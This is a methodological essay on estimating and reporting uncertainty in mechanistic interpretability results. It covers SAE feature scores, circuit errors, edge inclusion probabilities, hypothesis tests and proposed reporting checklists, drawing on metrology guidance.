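Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when a team scores five SAEs on the same four corpora. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other. Checkpoints are nested in training runs, passages in corpora and features in SAEs. A crossed design can reveal an interaction between the two factors, but a nested design can't separate that interaction from the effect of the inner factor.

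Van der Ben and colleagues varied one choice at a time, so their model of autointerpretability scores has no interaction terms. Under that model, changing the corpus shifts every feature's score by the same amount. Their detection scores for Pythia-160M don't fit this model. The average score varies between corpora with a standard deviation of only 0.014, while the published reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a single feature. Most of what the study lists under "corpus" must therefore be an interaction between corpus and feature. This interaction largely cancels in an average over hundreds of features, but it applies in full to a claim about one feature.

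### Estimating the components

JCGM shows the calculation for a nested design. A laboratory calibrates a 10-volt standard by taking five readings on each of ten days. Readings from the same day have a standard deviation of 85 microvolts. If nothing else varied, the daily means would have a standard deviation of $85/\sqrt5 = 38$ microvolts, but the observed value is 57. The excess is the between-day component, $s_B$:

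$$57^2 = s_B^2 + \frac{85^2}{5}, \qquad s_B \approx 43 \text{ microvolts}.$$

The overall mean has a standard uncertainty of $57/\sqrt{10} = 18$ microvolts. If the laboratory treated all 50 readings as independent, it would get 13 microvolts. The same arithmetic works with trained SAEs in place of days and prompt samples in place of readings.

The day effect in this example is significant at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level. JCGM still calls it imprudent to leave the effect out, because that could understate the uncertainty. An author who finds "no significant effect of seed" should likewise keep the seed component in the budget. The subtraction can give a negative variance when the readings are noisy. Software usually reports the negative value as zero, but that zero isn't evidence that the factor has no effect.

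For designs with gaps or unequal group sizes, statisticians use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), as van der Ben's team did. REML estimates the variances that make the observed scatter most probable. None of these methods can detect an error that is the same at every level, such as a faulty reference voltage on all ten days.

### What three or four levels can tell

Interpretability studies often have thousands of prompts but only three seeds or four corpora. The number of seeds or corpora limits how precisely a study can estimate the uncertainty each contributes. The table gives JCGM's figures for the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation, along with the 95% interval for the true value as a multiple of the estimate. Both assume normally distributed effects.

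| Levels | Relative uncertainty | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 4 | 42% | 0.57 to 3.7 times |
| 5 | 36% | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.5 times |

If four prompt templates give a standard deviation of 0.10, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.37. Running more prompts per template would hardly narrow this range.

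### Budget one: the detection score of a feature

The first budget starts from the variance shares that van der Ben and colleagues published for detection scores on Pythia-160M. Averaging over $n$ levels of a factor divides its share by $n$. The table gives the shares for a single run, in percent, and the results of applying this rule to three larger designs.

| Source | One run | 5 draws | 4 corpora | 4 corpora, new passages for each |
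|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Draw | 20 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Explainer | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Architecture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total variance** | **100** | **84** | **55** | **40** |
| **Standard deviation, relative to one run** | **1.00** | **0.92** | **0.74** | **0.63** |

Averaging over five draws reduces the standard deviation by about 8%, and averaging over four corpora reduces it by about 26%. The last column is a more realistic version of the four-corpus design. Passages are nested in corpora, so scoring a feature on four corpora also means using four sets of passages. Averaging then reduces the draw component too, for a total reduction of 37%.

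This may count some noise twice, since the 60% for the corpus already includes some noise from new passages. If it includes the full 20% for draws, the effect of the corpus alone is 40% and the reduction is 34% instead of 37%, which hardly changes the comparison between designs.

The shares have no units, so they can't give a "plus or minus" alone. The published standard deviations and reliability figures imply a total uncertainty of roughly 0.11 to 0.14 for one feature scored once. The average detection score is about 0.65 and guessing gives 0.5, so a single run can barely distinguish a typical feature's explanation from a useless one.

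The budget omits the scoring model, the layer and the SAE's training seed because the study didn't vary them. An author reporting on a particular SAE would drop the architecture line, and an author comparing architectures would treat it as the signal.

### Where to spend the compute

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw by default because it uses the fewest resources. In their own records, however, repeating the draw and repeating the corpus each took about 1,200 language model calls per repetition (5,970 for five draws and 4,705 for four corpora). The better choice depends on which component is larger, and that differs between the four scores. The table shows how much each design reduces the standard deviation on Pythia-160M, if nothing else changes.

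| Score | 5 draws | 4 corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 23% | 16% |
| Detection | 8% | 26% |
| Fuzzing | 5% | 20% |
| Purity | 29% | 9% |

A team could also ask how many draws to take within each corpus. Let $V_c$ and $V_d$ be the variances for corpus and draw, $c_1$ the cost of preparing a new corpus and $c_2$ the cost of scoring one draw. For a fixed budget, the number of draws per corpus that minimises the uncertainty is

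$$n_d = \sqrt{\frac{V_d}{V_c}\cdot\frac{c_1}{c_2}}.$$

For detection, $V_d/V_c$ is one third, so a second draw from the same corpus is worth taking only if preparing a corpus takes several times as many resources as scoring a draw. Otherwise the team should take one draw from each of as many corpora as it can.

This assumes the claim is about text in general. If a team only wants to know how well an explanation works on the Pile, the corpus is part of the measurand, and its 60% should be removed from the budget. Draws then make up half of the remaining variance, and averaging over five of them reduces the standard deviation by 23% instead of 8%. If the claim is about the average over exactly these four corpora, scoring all four removes the corpus component. The 15 left in the table applies when readers want to generalise to a fifth corpus.

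### Budget two: the error of a circuit

The second budget is for a circuit that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the indirect object task. Its circuit error, the share of prompts on which it disagrees with the full model, is 0.69. The standard deviation of this error was 0.051 (variance 0.00262) across the 100 bootstrap reruns of the search and 0.049 across the seven search settings.

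Adding the two in quadrature (squaring them, adding, and taking the square root) gives

$$u = \sqrt{0.051^2 + 0.049^2} \approx 0.071.$$

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.69 ± 0.14. The calculation uses the full standard deviation across settings because the reported error comes from one setting, not an average of seven.

An author who has not run a bootstrap can start from $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to estimate the sampling component for an error rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts. This is better than borrowing the bootstrap's average coefficient of variation over all models and tasks (0.123) from a summary, because the coefficient ranges from 0.04 to 0.29 between cases and tends to be higher where the error is low. Here, the average would give a sampling component of $0.123 \times 0.69 = 0.085$ and a total of about 0.10, or ±0.20, which overstates the combined uncertainty by about 40%.

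By that formula, resampling about 80 test prompts would produce the observed standard deviation of 0.051 even if the circuit were fixed. The scatter could therefore come mostly from testing on few prompts, even though the search returned quite different edges each time. A larger test set would show whether it does.

The relative sizes of the two components differ between tasks in the same model. The figures below use the same calculation for all three tasks.

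| Task | Circuit error | Prompt sample | Settings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Indirect object | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.035 |

Nearly all of the settings component comes from the type of ablation. On Greater-Than, mean ablation by position has an error of 0.41, while the other six settings have errors of 0.19 or 0.20. On the indirect object task, all five settings with counterfactual ablation agree to two decimal places. An author who names the ablation type as part of the claim can therefore leave its contribution out of the budget. For the indirect object circuit, this leaves 0.69 ± 0.10, and almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts.

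The budget's largest omission is the choice of dataset. The average errors on newly generated prompts (0.22) and on paraphrased ones (0.18) are far outside 0.69 ± 0.14. The bootstrap can't detect this difference because it only redraws prompts from the original dataset. The budget also omits variation across training runs of the model and any interaction between prompts and settings, since the bootstrap used only the default settings.

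### Chosen methods are not a random sample

The prompt component has a clear meaning because a bootstrap imitates random sampling. The settings component lacks a clear meaning because nobody drew the seven settings at random from a population of reasonable methods, and it's unclear what that population would be. An interval that includes the spread across settings therefore has no known coverage, so nobody can say that 95% of such intervals would contain the right value.

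The choice of settings can also change the component without adding any information. Suppose the team had tried five more scoring algorithms with counterfactual ablation, and each had an error of 0.69. The standard deviation would drop from 0.049 to 0.038, although the team would have learned nothing more about the effect of ablation.

JCGM would answer that the interval expresses a degree of belief, which it explains through betting. Somebody gives an event a probability of 0.5 if they are equally willing to bet on it or against it. By the same reasoning, an author who reports 0.69 ± 0.14 at 95% should be willing to bet at 19 to 1 that another reasonable analysis would land between 0.55 and 0.83. This is a useful test of whether the author believes the budget. A laboratory that generated its own prompts would probably have obtained a result outside that interval.

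An author can treat the lowest and highest results as the limits of a rectangular distribution. Here they are 0.69 and 0.82, which gives a standard uncertainty of $0.065/\sqrt3 = 0.038$. Adding near-duplicate settings no longer changes the uncertainty. But the reported value of 0.69 is at one end of the range. When the limits aren't symmetric about the estimate, JCGM suggests it may be appropriate to move the estimate to the midpoint, which is 0.755. That is hard to defend when five of the seven settings gave 0.69.

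The limits may also be too narrow. Méloux and colleagues tried eight settings for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Seven had errors between 0.05 and 0.08, but the eighth, zero ablation, had an error of 0.00. Limits based on those seven would have excluded that result. A rectangular distribution works best when an author has a reason for the limits that doesn't depend on which settings someone happened to try.

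The uncertainties can be reported as separate terms, as particle physicists often do with statistical and systematic uncertainties. In 2012, the ATLAS collaboration announced its discovery of the Higgs boson with a mass of 126.0 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 0.4 (systematic) GeV. Similarly, the circuit error would be 0.69 ± 0.05 (prompts) ± 0.05 (settings), with both terms as standard uncertainties. This lets readers see that more prompts would reduce only the first term.

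JCGM objects to treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently because anyone who uses the result in a further calculation needs a single uncertainty, and because an effect that is random in one use can be systematic in another. These are good reasons to calculate a total, but not to leave out the parts, which a reader can easily combine but can't recover from the total. Publishing the parts doesn't solve the coverage problem, since somebody still has to decide what the 0.05 for settings means, but it avoids hiding that doubtful number inside a more reliable one.

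In a multiverse analysis, a practice best known from psychology, researchers run every combination of choices they consider defensible and publish all the results. They don't need to assign probabilities to the methods. For the circuit error, five settings give 0.69 and the other two give 0.72 and 0.82. Listing each result with its setting is more informative than reporting a standard deviation or a range, because readers can see that the ablation causes the differences.

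If 80% of the analyses in a multiverse support a conclusion, that doesn't make the conclusion 80% probable, because the researchers chose which analyses to include. Weak analyses also count as much as strong ones unless someone removes them. The number of runs grows quickly, with five choices of four options each requiring 1,024. The seven settings here mostly change one choice at a time from a common baseline, so they aren't a full multiverse and would miss interactions between choices.

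Quadrature is best suited to choices that are actually sampled at random, such as seeds, prompts and the prompts that supply replacement activations. For a few named methods, listing each result is more honest and takes no more space. If a later calculation needs a single number, a rectangular distribution is a reasonable stopgap, provided the author gives the distribution's limits and the reason for them.

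### Inclusion probabilities for circuits

A budget in standard deviations works for a score but not for the circuit itself, which is a set of edges. An author can instead give each edge an inclusion probability, the share of repeated searches that select it. If the search returns circuits $C_1, \dots, C_B$ on $B$ resampled datasets, the estimate for edge $e$ is

$$\hat\pi_e = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{e \in C_b\}.$$

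With 100 resamples, the simulation error of $\hat\pi_e$ is at most 0.05. For SAE features, the equivalent of $\hat\pi_e$ is the reappearance probability, which Gerasimov and colleagues estimated from 96 training runs. Estimating it requires a matching rule that defines which features count as the same.

The edge frequencies that Méloux and colleagues computed from 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small have the same form. Only 44 edges appear in at least half of those circuits. (The paper's caption gives seven edges above 80%, but its table lists four.) Since the researchers chose the settings, these frequencies describe agreement between methods and aren't probabilities in the sampling sense.

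Inclusion probabilities also explain an average overlap. Two independent searches share $\sum_e \pi_e^2$ edges on average, and each returns $\sum_e \pi_e$, so their expected Jaccard index is roughly

$$J \approx \frac{\sum_e \pi_e^2}{2\sum_e \pi_e - \sum_e \pi_e^2}.$$

Suppose ten edges always appear and 20 others each appear half the time. A typical circuit then has 20 edges, two circuits share about 15, and $J$ is about 0.6. Reported alone, that value could suggest that the whole circuit is unreliable, but the edge probabilities show that ten edges are dependable and 20 are doubtful.

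An edge with a probability of 0.5 can be uncertain for different reasons. If $\pi_{e|s}$ is the probability under setting $s$, then

$$\pi_e(1-\pi_e) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_{e|s}(1-\pi_{e|s})\big]}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\pi_{e|s}\big)}_{\text{settings}}.$$

One edge might appear in half of the resamples with each of two algorithms. All of its variance (0.25) then comes from the prompts, and more data should settle whether it belongs. Another edge might always appear with one algorithm and never with the other. Its variance is also 0.25, but all of it comes from the choice of algorithm, so more data won't help.

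Inclusion probabilities don't show how edges depend on each other. If a model has two redundant routes and each search finds one of them, the edges on both routes have probabilities near 0.5, although the two routes never appear in the same circuit. A circuit made of all edges above a cut-off could contain both routes or neither. Publishing the individual circuits along with the probabilities lets readers check for such patterns.

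### Passing uncertainty on to a later claim

Researchers usually find a circuit in order to do something with it, such as editing the model or comparing two tasks. The uncertainty in the edges then carries over to the later result. The propagation law can't handle this step because it needs a smooth function of numerical inputs, and a circuit is neither a number nor a smooth function of the prompts. The alternative is to rerun everything from the beginning:

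1. Split the prompts into one part for the search and one for testing, and resample each part with replacement.
2. Draw a new seed, and a new value for any other arbitrary choice.
3. Run the search and select a circuit.
4. Carry out the edit or comparison with that circuit, and record the result on the test prompts.
5. Repeat, and use the spread of the recorded results as the uncertainty.

Splitting the prompts before resampling keeps copies of the same prompt from ending up in both parts. Named options, such as the type of ablation, are better kept in separate loops so that their effect stays visible.

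An invented example shows what a shortcut can miss. A team finds a circuit, edits it, and reduces a model's gender bias by 0.35. Bootstrapping only the test prompts gives a standard uncertainty of 0.03. When the team reruns the whole pipeline, 80% of the circuits contain a crucial edge and again reduce the bias by about 0.35. The other 20% lack the edge and reduce it by only 0.05. The mean reduction is 0.29, and its standard deviation is

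$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.35 - 0.05)^2} \approx 0.12.$$

This is four times the first figure. The results also form two clusters, so the team should report both and how often each occurs. If the claim is only about the edit the team made, 0.03 is the right uncertainty, because that circuit no longer varies. The 0.12 applies to a claim that this way of finding and editing circuits reduces bias.

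Rerunning also accounts for shared errors, such as those in two results that rely on the same SAE. JCGM notes that treating the common quantity as a separate input avoids the need to calculate a covariance. Rerunning does this automatically if each rerun trains a new SAE and uses it for both results.

Reruns take a lot of compute, but a rough figure doesn't need hundreds of them. For normally distributed results, 20 reruns determine the standard deviation to within about 16%, and 30 to within about 13%. If a team doesn't have the compute to retrain an SAE even five times, it can rerun the less demanding steps and take the seed component from an earlier study, listing it as a Type B estimate.

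## How should the uncertainty of a mechanistic claim be reported?

A combined uncertainty is of little use unless readers know what it includes. In "faithfulness 0.86 ± 0.04", the 0.04 could describe the scatter between prompts, seeds or ablations, and it could be one standard deviation or two. Metrologists have detailed rules for avoiding this confusion, and most also apply to interpretability.

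### What the GUM requires

When in doubt, JCGM advises authors to give too much information rather than too little. A result with an expanded uncertainty should come with:

- a full definition of the measurand,
- the coverage factor $k$, the approximate level of confidence and how the author determined it,
- every uncertainty component, its size and how the author evaluated it,
- the correlations between inputs and the degrees of freedom behind each component,
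- every correction and constant in the analysis, with its source,
- the measurement model and enough detail to redo the calculation.

In interpretability, the measurement model is usually a program. JCGM lets authors cite the program in place of a formula, provided it is clear how they got the result and its uncertainty. A public code repository could meet this requirement if the paper names the exact version.

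JCGM prefers to reserve "±" for expanded uncertainties, because readers tend to read it as an interval with a high level of confidence. Authors can state a standard uncertainty in words or put it in brackets after the digits it applies to, so 0.857(21) means an estimate of 0.857 with a standard uncertainty of 0.021. Two significant digits are usually enough for an uncertainty. JCGM also restricts the term "confidence interval" to cases where, among other conditions, every component is Type A. If the budget has a Type B component, the author should use "level of confidence" instead, and JCGM considers that level "rather uncertain" in most cases.

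The conference checklist printed in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a warning about symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values. Suppose a feature reappears in 48 of 50 training runs. Two standard errors on either side of 0.96 gives an upper limit of 1.015, but a probability can't exceed 1. An exact 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 0.995.

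### Model sentences for four kinds of claim

All figures in the four model sentences are illustrative. The first reports a score:

> On the indirect object task, the circuit's faithfulness (the ratio of mean logit differences) is 0.86 when the nodes outside it are mean-ablated, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 from sampling 400 prompts. Under resample ablation, faithfulness is 0.75.

The words "from the sampling of 400 prompts" keep readers from assuming that the 0.02 covers seeds or ablations. Reporting the second score separately shows how much the result depends on the ablation, without adding the difference between the scores to the uncertainty. Ablating nodes suits a circuit defined as a list of attention heads.

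A set, such as the edges of a circuit, needs frequencies:

> Of the circuit's 30 edges, 12 recur in at least 90 of 100 searches on bootstrap resamples of the prompts, 15 recur in 50–89, and 3 recur in fewer than 50. The mean Jaccard index between searches is 0.5. The code repository lists the frequency of every edge.

Whether an edge passes the 90% cut-off depends partly on chance. An edge with a long-run frequency of 87% would reach at least 90 out of 100 nearly a quarter of the time. The full list therefore matters more than the number of edges above any cut-off.

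For a label, the author can surround the words with results that do have an uncertainty:

> In this SAE, feature 4,211 is active mainly on passages about contract law. The explanation's detection score averages 0.74 over five draws of passages from the Pile (standard error 0.02). All five SAEs trained with other seeds contain a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with this feature's direction. The label "formal agreements" fits the same passages about as well.

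The sentence uses "is active on" because "represents" would suggest that the model uses the feature to stand for contract law, and showing that would take an intervention. The score of 0.74 measures how well the explanation separates active passages from inactive ones. A rival label can separate them equally well, so the score is not a 74% probability that the label is right.

When comparing two methods, the author should report the uncertainty of the difference:

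> The mean detection score was 0.021 higher for SAEs of design A than for SAEs of design B, using the same passages and scoring model. The expanded uncertainty of the difference is 0.018 ($k$ = 2.31, five training seeds per design, level of confidence about 95%).

Separate error bars can hide such a difference. If the two designs' errors are independent and equally large, each mean has a 95% interval of about ±0.016. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.003 to 0.039, which excludes zero. Each observation here is a training run, so scoring more features per SAE would not substitute for training with more seeds.

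Authors who claim that one method beats another also have to say which score they used. Van der Ben and colleagues compared SAE designs by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation across features. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka and ReLU designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on the simulation score, 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. An author who computed all three scores but published only the simulation score would make the difference look much more general than it is.

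### A budget for one claim

The budget below extends the illustrative score of 0.857. The claim is that a fixed circuit has this faithfulness score under mean ablation for indirect object prompts in general. The team found the circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on another, with 50 prompts in each of eight templates.

| Source | Evaluation | Size (standard uncertainty) | Would more data shrink it? |
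|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts within templates | Type A, scatter within the eight templates | 0.021 | Yes, more prompts |
| Choice of templates | Type A, scatter between templates | 0.021 | Yes, but only more templates |
| Averages used for mean ablation | Type A, ten redraws of the reference prompts | 0.010 | Yes, more reference prompts |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Type B, limits of ±0.01 | 0.006 | No, but higher precision would |
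| **Combined** | | **0.032** | |
| Ablation (mean or resample) | Stated in the claim; 0.75 under resample ablation | Not in the total | No |
| Other circuits that fit equally well | Listed separately | Not in the total | No |

The first two lines are based on only eight template averages, so the total has about nine effective degrees of freedom. The coverage factor is therefore 2.26 instead of 2, and the team would report a faithfulness of 0.857 ± 0.072 with about 95% confidence.

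Using ten times as many prompts per template would reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 0.032 to 0.025. If the team limited the claim to these eight templates, the second line of the budget would no longer apply, and the uncertainty would be 0.024 with no extra work. Both approaches are legitimate, but they support different claims, and readers can tell which one applies only if the report defines the measurand.

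The last two rows have no standard uncertainty, but leaving them out would suggest that the team hadn't considered those sources. Another row could list sources that the team knows about but did not evaluate, such as the model's own training seed when the claim is about language models in general.

### Proposals for circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning a circuit search on bootstrap resamples of the prompts and reporting the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They stress that this threshold is tentative and that authors whose circuits fall short of it should add a caveat. They also recommend varying the search settings and the strength of the intervention, and disclosing when a mechanism appears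 only under particular settings.

Their own results show that the threshold is hard to meet. Averaged over models and tasks, their circuits had a mean overlap of only 0.56 under bootstrap resampling, and the only perfect score came from a circuit with a single edge. They acknowledge that the Jaccard index treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit could have a stable core and still score poorly. The coefficient of variation has a different weakness. It divides the standard deviation by the average error, which penalises circuits with low error. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a coefficient of 0.03 for a poor circuit with an error of 0.70, but 0.40 for a good one with an error of 0.05. Reporting the standard deviation itself avoids this problem.

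None of this shows whether a circuit performs the task attributed to it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether a given circuit has the properties researchers claim for it. They point out that the significance of a faithfulness score is unclear without a reference point.

Three of their tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit fails when the data contradict that assumption:

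- Equivalence: The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other. With the tolerance they used, the circuit must score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- Independence: The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. If they are related, the rest of the model still contains information about the task.
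- Minimality: The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a randomly added path does, in over 90% of comparisons. Rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary. The test includes a correction for the number of edges tested.

These tests were applied to six published circuits, two of which came from the Tracr compiler. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. For example, in a sentence about the Dursleys, it completes the second "Durs" with "ley".

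| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The paper's caption describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but its text treats ticks as passes, which is also what the definitions imply.)

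Failing the equivalence test is hard to interpret by itself because the standard is so strict. A circuit fails if it scores slightly below the full model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. The minimality result is easier to use. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

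A circuit can also pass because the test had too few prompts. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 75% of prompts, so it is clearly not equivalent. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects only if one side wins at least 17 times, so the circuit would pass about 77% of the time. With 500 prompts, it would almost certainly fail. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. An author can show this problem by reporting an interval. If the circuit wins on 12 of 20 prompts, the 95% interval for its long-run share of wins is 36% to 81%, which is far too wide to establish equivalence.

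Their other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits, and here a circuit passes by rejecting the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing harder:

- Sufficiency: The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of them.
- Partial necessity: The null hypothesis is that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons.

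The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Python circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Ablating any of the four did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The hand-found circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most fail the ideal tests.

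Ablation damage was an unreliable measure by itself. For the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits, when the replacement values came from a matched partner prompt, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. Reports of partial necessity tests should therefore state which ablation was used, as reports of faithfulness scores should.

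### Proposals for feature scores

For autointerpretability scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check. A team repeats the scoring several times while varying one choice, by default the sample of passages. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws in either of their models, with a highest value of 0.35. That doesn't make the scores useless, because the ICC describes a single run. For an average over $m$ independent draws, it becomes

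$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}.$$

The detection score on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18, so an average over five draws would have an ICC of 0.52 and narrowly pass. An author who publishes averages should report their ICC and the number of draws in each average.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
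| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the team selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws; a single draw counts as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
| Stability | At least one of the ICC and the overlap between top lists |

The checklist takes up little space in a paper and would allow many comparisons between studies. Its most important omission is the scoring model. It also has no item for the SAE's training seed, its layer or the number of non-activating passages. Authors should also name the version of the ICC.

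### What each proposal leaves out

| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Whether a search returns the same edges and error with other prompts or settings | Whether the circuit is better than a random one; the model's training seed |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether one fixed circuit is sufficient, necessary and free of spare edges | Whether a new search would find it; how the result changes with other settings |
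| Van der Ben and colleagues | Whether a feature's score and rank survive a rerun | The scoring model and SAE seed; whether a repeatable score is valid |
| Conference checklist | Whether error bars exist and what they capture | Which sources they should capture |

The circuit proposals complement each other because one tests the search for a circuit and the other tests the circuit it finds. A paper that compares SAE designs could satisfy the conference checklist with error bars over prompts and still omit the uncertainty from training seeds. None of the proposals produces a combined uncertainty for a particular claim, so an author still needs a budget to combine their results.

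### Conference rules

Interpretability venues have begun to encourage this kind of work. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers*, for a workshop on interpreting language models at the end of October 2026, introduces a special track on reproducibility and reliability. It invites papers of up to six pages that repeat established results, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models. The workshop also has a reproducibility challenge, in which participants revisit selected papers, including their baselines. In machine learning more broadly, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes an existing reproducibility challenge an official track of the 2026 conference on a trial basis.

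These calls reward people who check results after publication. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 applied some pressure before publication by saying they would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations, and would evaluate papers for reproducibility. But a paper could meet both conditions without reporting any error bars.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field still has no standardised system for auditing experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. Experts could use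 the platform to develop guidelines, and a later replication could replace a Type B guess in an uncertainty budget with a measured value.

### The cost of repeating the work

Training an SAE on a large model takes so much compute that many teams can train only one, but many other kinds of repetition need much less. In methods such as edge attribution patching, an edge's score is an average over prompts, so a team can store every edge's score on every prompt and resample the stored scores. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. The team can then repeat the selection step 100 times without computing more gradients, although it must still run the model to measure each new circuit's error.

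SAE seeds have no comparable shortcut. A team with one SAE can limit its claim to that SAE, which removes the seed from the budget. This is reasonable for a claim such as "switching off this feature reduces the model's bias", because the edit uses that particular SAE. It doesn't work for "the model has a feature for legal language" or for a comparison between two training methods. For those, the team could use a seed component estimated on a smaller model, but results for apparently similar SAEs have differed so much between laboratories that this estimate may be badly wrong. The objection therefore holds for general claims about large models, and a team that can't retrain should list the seed as "not evaluated".

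### False precision

Another objection is that a budget can make guesses look like measurements. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is uncertain by about half its value, and the limits of a Type B estimate may be little more than an opinion. Once these numbers are combined into a total such as 0.032, a reader can't see how weak some of them are.

Omitting the uncertainty from prompts and seeds gives a stronger impression of precision than reporting a rough estimate, because readers may assume that the second digit of a bare "87%" is meaningful. With even a rough standard deviation, they know whether to expect changes of 1 point or 10. This argument is weaker for the probability that a label is correct, because nobody can check whether such probabilities are calibrated, so listing the rival labels and the evidence for each is better than attaching a number. For the rest of the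 budget, rounding the total and publishing each line with its evaluation type lets readers discount the lines they don't trust.

### Thresholds that become targets

Any pass mark gives authors a reason to adjust their methods until they pass. The proposed thresholds are easy to reach in unhelpful ways:

- Two random circuits that each keep a share $f$ of a model's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about $f/(2-f)$. An author can therefore exceed 0.8 by keeping more than 89% of the edges.
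- For the top ten of 239 features, twice the chance overlap corresponds to about 0.8 shared features. Two lists with one feature in common would pass.
- A circuit is more likely to pass the equivalence test if its authors use fewer prompts.

The people who proposed the numerical thresholds attach caveats to them. Méloux and colleagues call for wider discussion before the field adopts principled ones, and van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison and say it doesn't guarantee validity. A threshold can still help a busy reviewer notice that a circuit with an overlap of 0.35 needs an explanation.

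Reviewers could reduce the incentive by asking for the value and its context instead of requiring the value to pass a threshold. For a circuit, the context would be the number of edges, the overlap expected by chance and the number of prompts. The acceptable value should also depend on how people will use the result. Someone who wants to edit a particular edge needs it to appear in almost every search, while someone who only wants to know which layers matter can accept edges that change between searches.
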